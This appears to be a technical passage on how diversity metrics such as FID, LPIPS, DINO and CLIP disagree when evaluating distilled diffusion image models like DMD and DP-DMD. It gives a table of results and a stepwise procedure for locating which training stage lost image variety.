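The measures can give very different results for the same model, as they did for the DP-DMD student in the ReSeed comparison. Its DINO diversity was higher than the teacher's (0.282 against 0.269). By LPIPS distance, it recovered only about a quarter of the diversity that the DMD student had lost (0.655 for the DMD student, 0.666 for DP-DMD and 0.696 for the teacher). Its FID was worse than that of the DMD student, which it was meant to improve on.

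FID is barely sensitive to same-prompt variety because it pools the images from all prompts. For example, if a single feature has a variance of 9 between prompts and 1 within each prompt, its total variance is 10. If a student loses half of the within-prompt variance, the total falls to 9.5, which adds $(\sqrt{10}-\sqrt{9.5})^2$, or 0.006, to FID. A uniform shift of 0.1 in the same feature, perhaps from slightly stronger colours, adds 0.01. A change in FID after a repair may therefore have little to do with variety.

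By LPIPS, two pictures of the same dog in the same pose can be far apart if the grass behind it differs. Wu and colleagues describe DINO features as more sensitive to structure and CLIP features as more sensitive to meaning, and their tests on COCO captions show that even these two can move in opposite directions:

| Four-step student | DINO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | DINO, SDXL | CLIP, SDXL |
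|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD | 0.210 | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.143 |
| DMD with an LPIPS loss | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.181 | 0.137 |
| DMD with a discriminator | 0.214 | 0.174 | 0.157 | 0.117 |
| DP-DMD | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.204 | 0.157 |
| Teacher | 0.288 | 0.204 | 0.269 | 0.219 |

Only DP-DMD improved both CLIP and DINO diversity on both models. With the LPIPS loss, CLIP diversity rose and DINO diversity fell on one model, and the reverse happened on the other.

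All average pairwise scores barely change when a rare kind of image disappears. Suppose a set contains two kinds of image, one of which makes up 5% of the total. If images of the same kind are 0.2 apart and images of different kinds are 0.4 apart, the average distance is 0.219. Removing the rare kind completely lowers it only to 0.200.

Pairwise similarities also don't capture the direction of the variation. Baghayi-Nejad and colleagues point out that rotating all the feature vectors together leaves every pairwise similarity unchanged. A set of images that varies in background colour can therefore score the same as one that varies in pose, even if the teacher's images vary only in pose.

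### A test for lost variety

The following procedure shows which stage of training reduced variety and whether the missing images mattered:

1. Choose about 100 prompts that training did not use. Include short ones that leave much open, because a long description may allow little variety in the first place.
2. Generate images from the same starting noises with the base model without guidance, the base model with guidance, and the model saved after each stage of training. The drop between neighbouring models shows what each stage cost.
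3. Calculate average pairwise distances with both DINO and CLIP features. Ten images per prompt are enough for this, as in the ReSeed experiments. As when measuring the retained share, confidence intervals come from resampling whole prompts.
4. For some prompts, list the kinds of image that the base model makes and count them for every model, by eye or with a multimodal model that answers a fixed question. This needs more images. A kind with a share of 1/16 is absent from ten images 52% of the time, and it takes 47 images to have a 95% chance of seeing it.
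5. Repeat the measurements using only images that match the prompt and have no obvious defects. If a model's lead disappears, its extra variety came from failures.
6. Show people whole sets of images from two models, without saying which is which. Ask which set is more varied and, separately, which they would rather have.
7. Test each repair at several strengths and compare the results at equal prompt agreement. Otherwise the strongest setting will usually look best on diversity alone.

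The stage at which a kind of image disappears also determines how a developer can restore it. If it is already missing from the guided base model, the developer can weaken the teacher's guidance at high noise. If it disappears during distillation, a first-step adapter can learn it from the teacher, which still makes it. If it disappears during reward training, the adapter would have to learn it from a model saved before that stage. None of the experiments above tried this.
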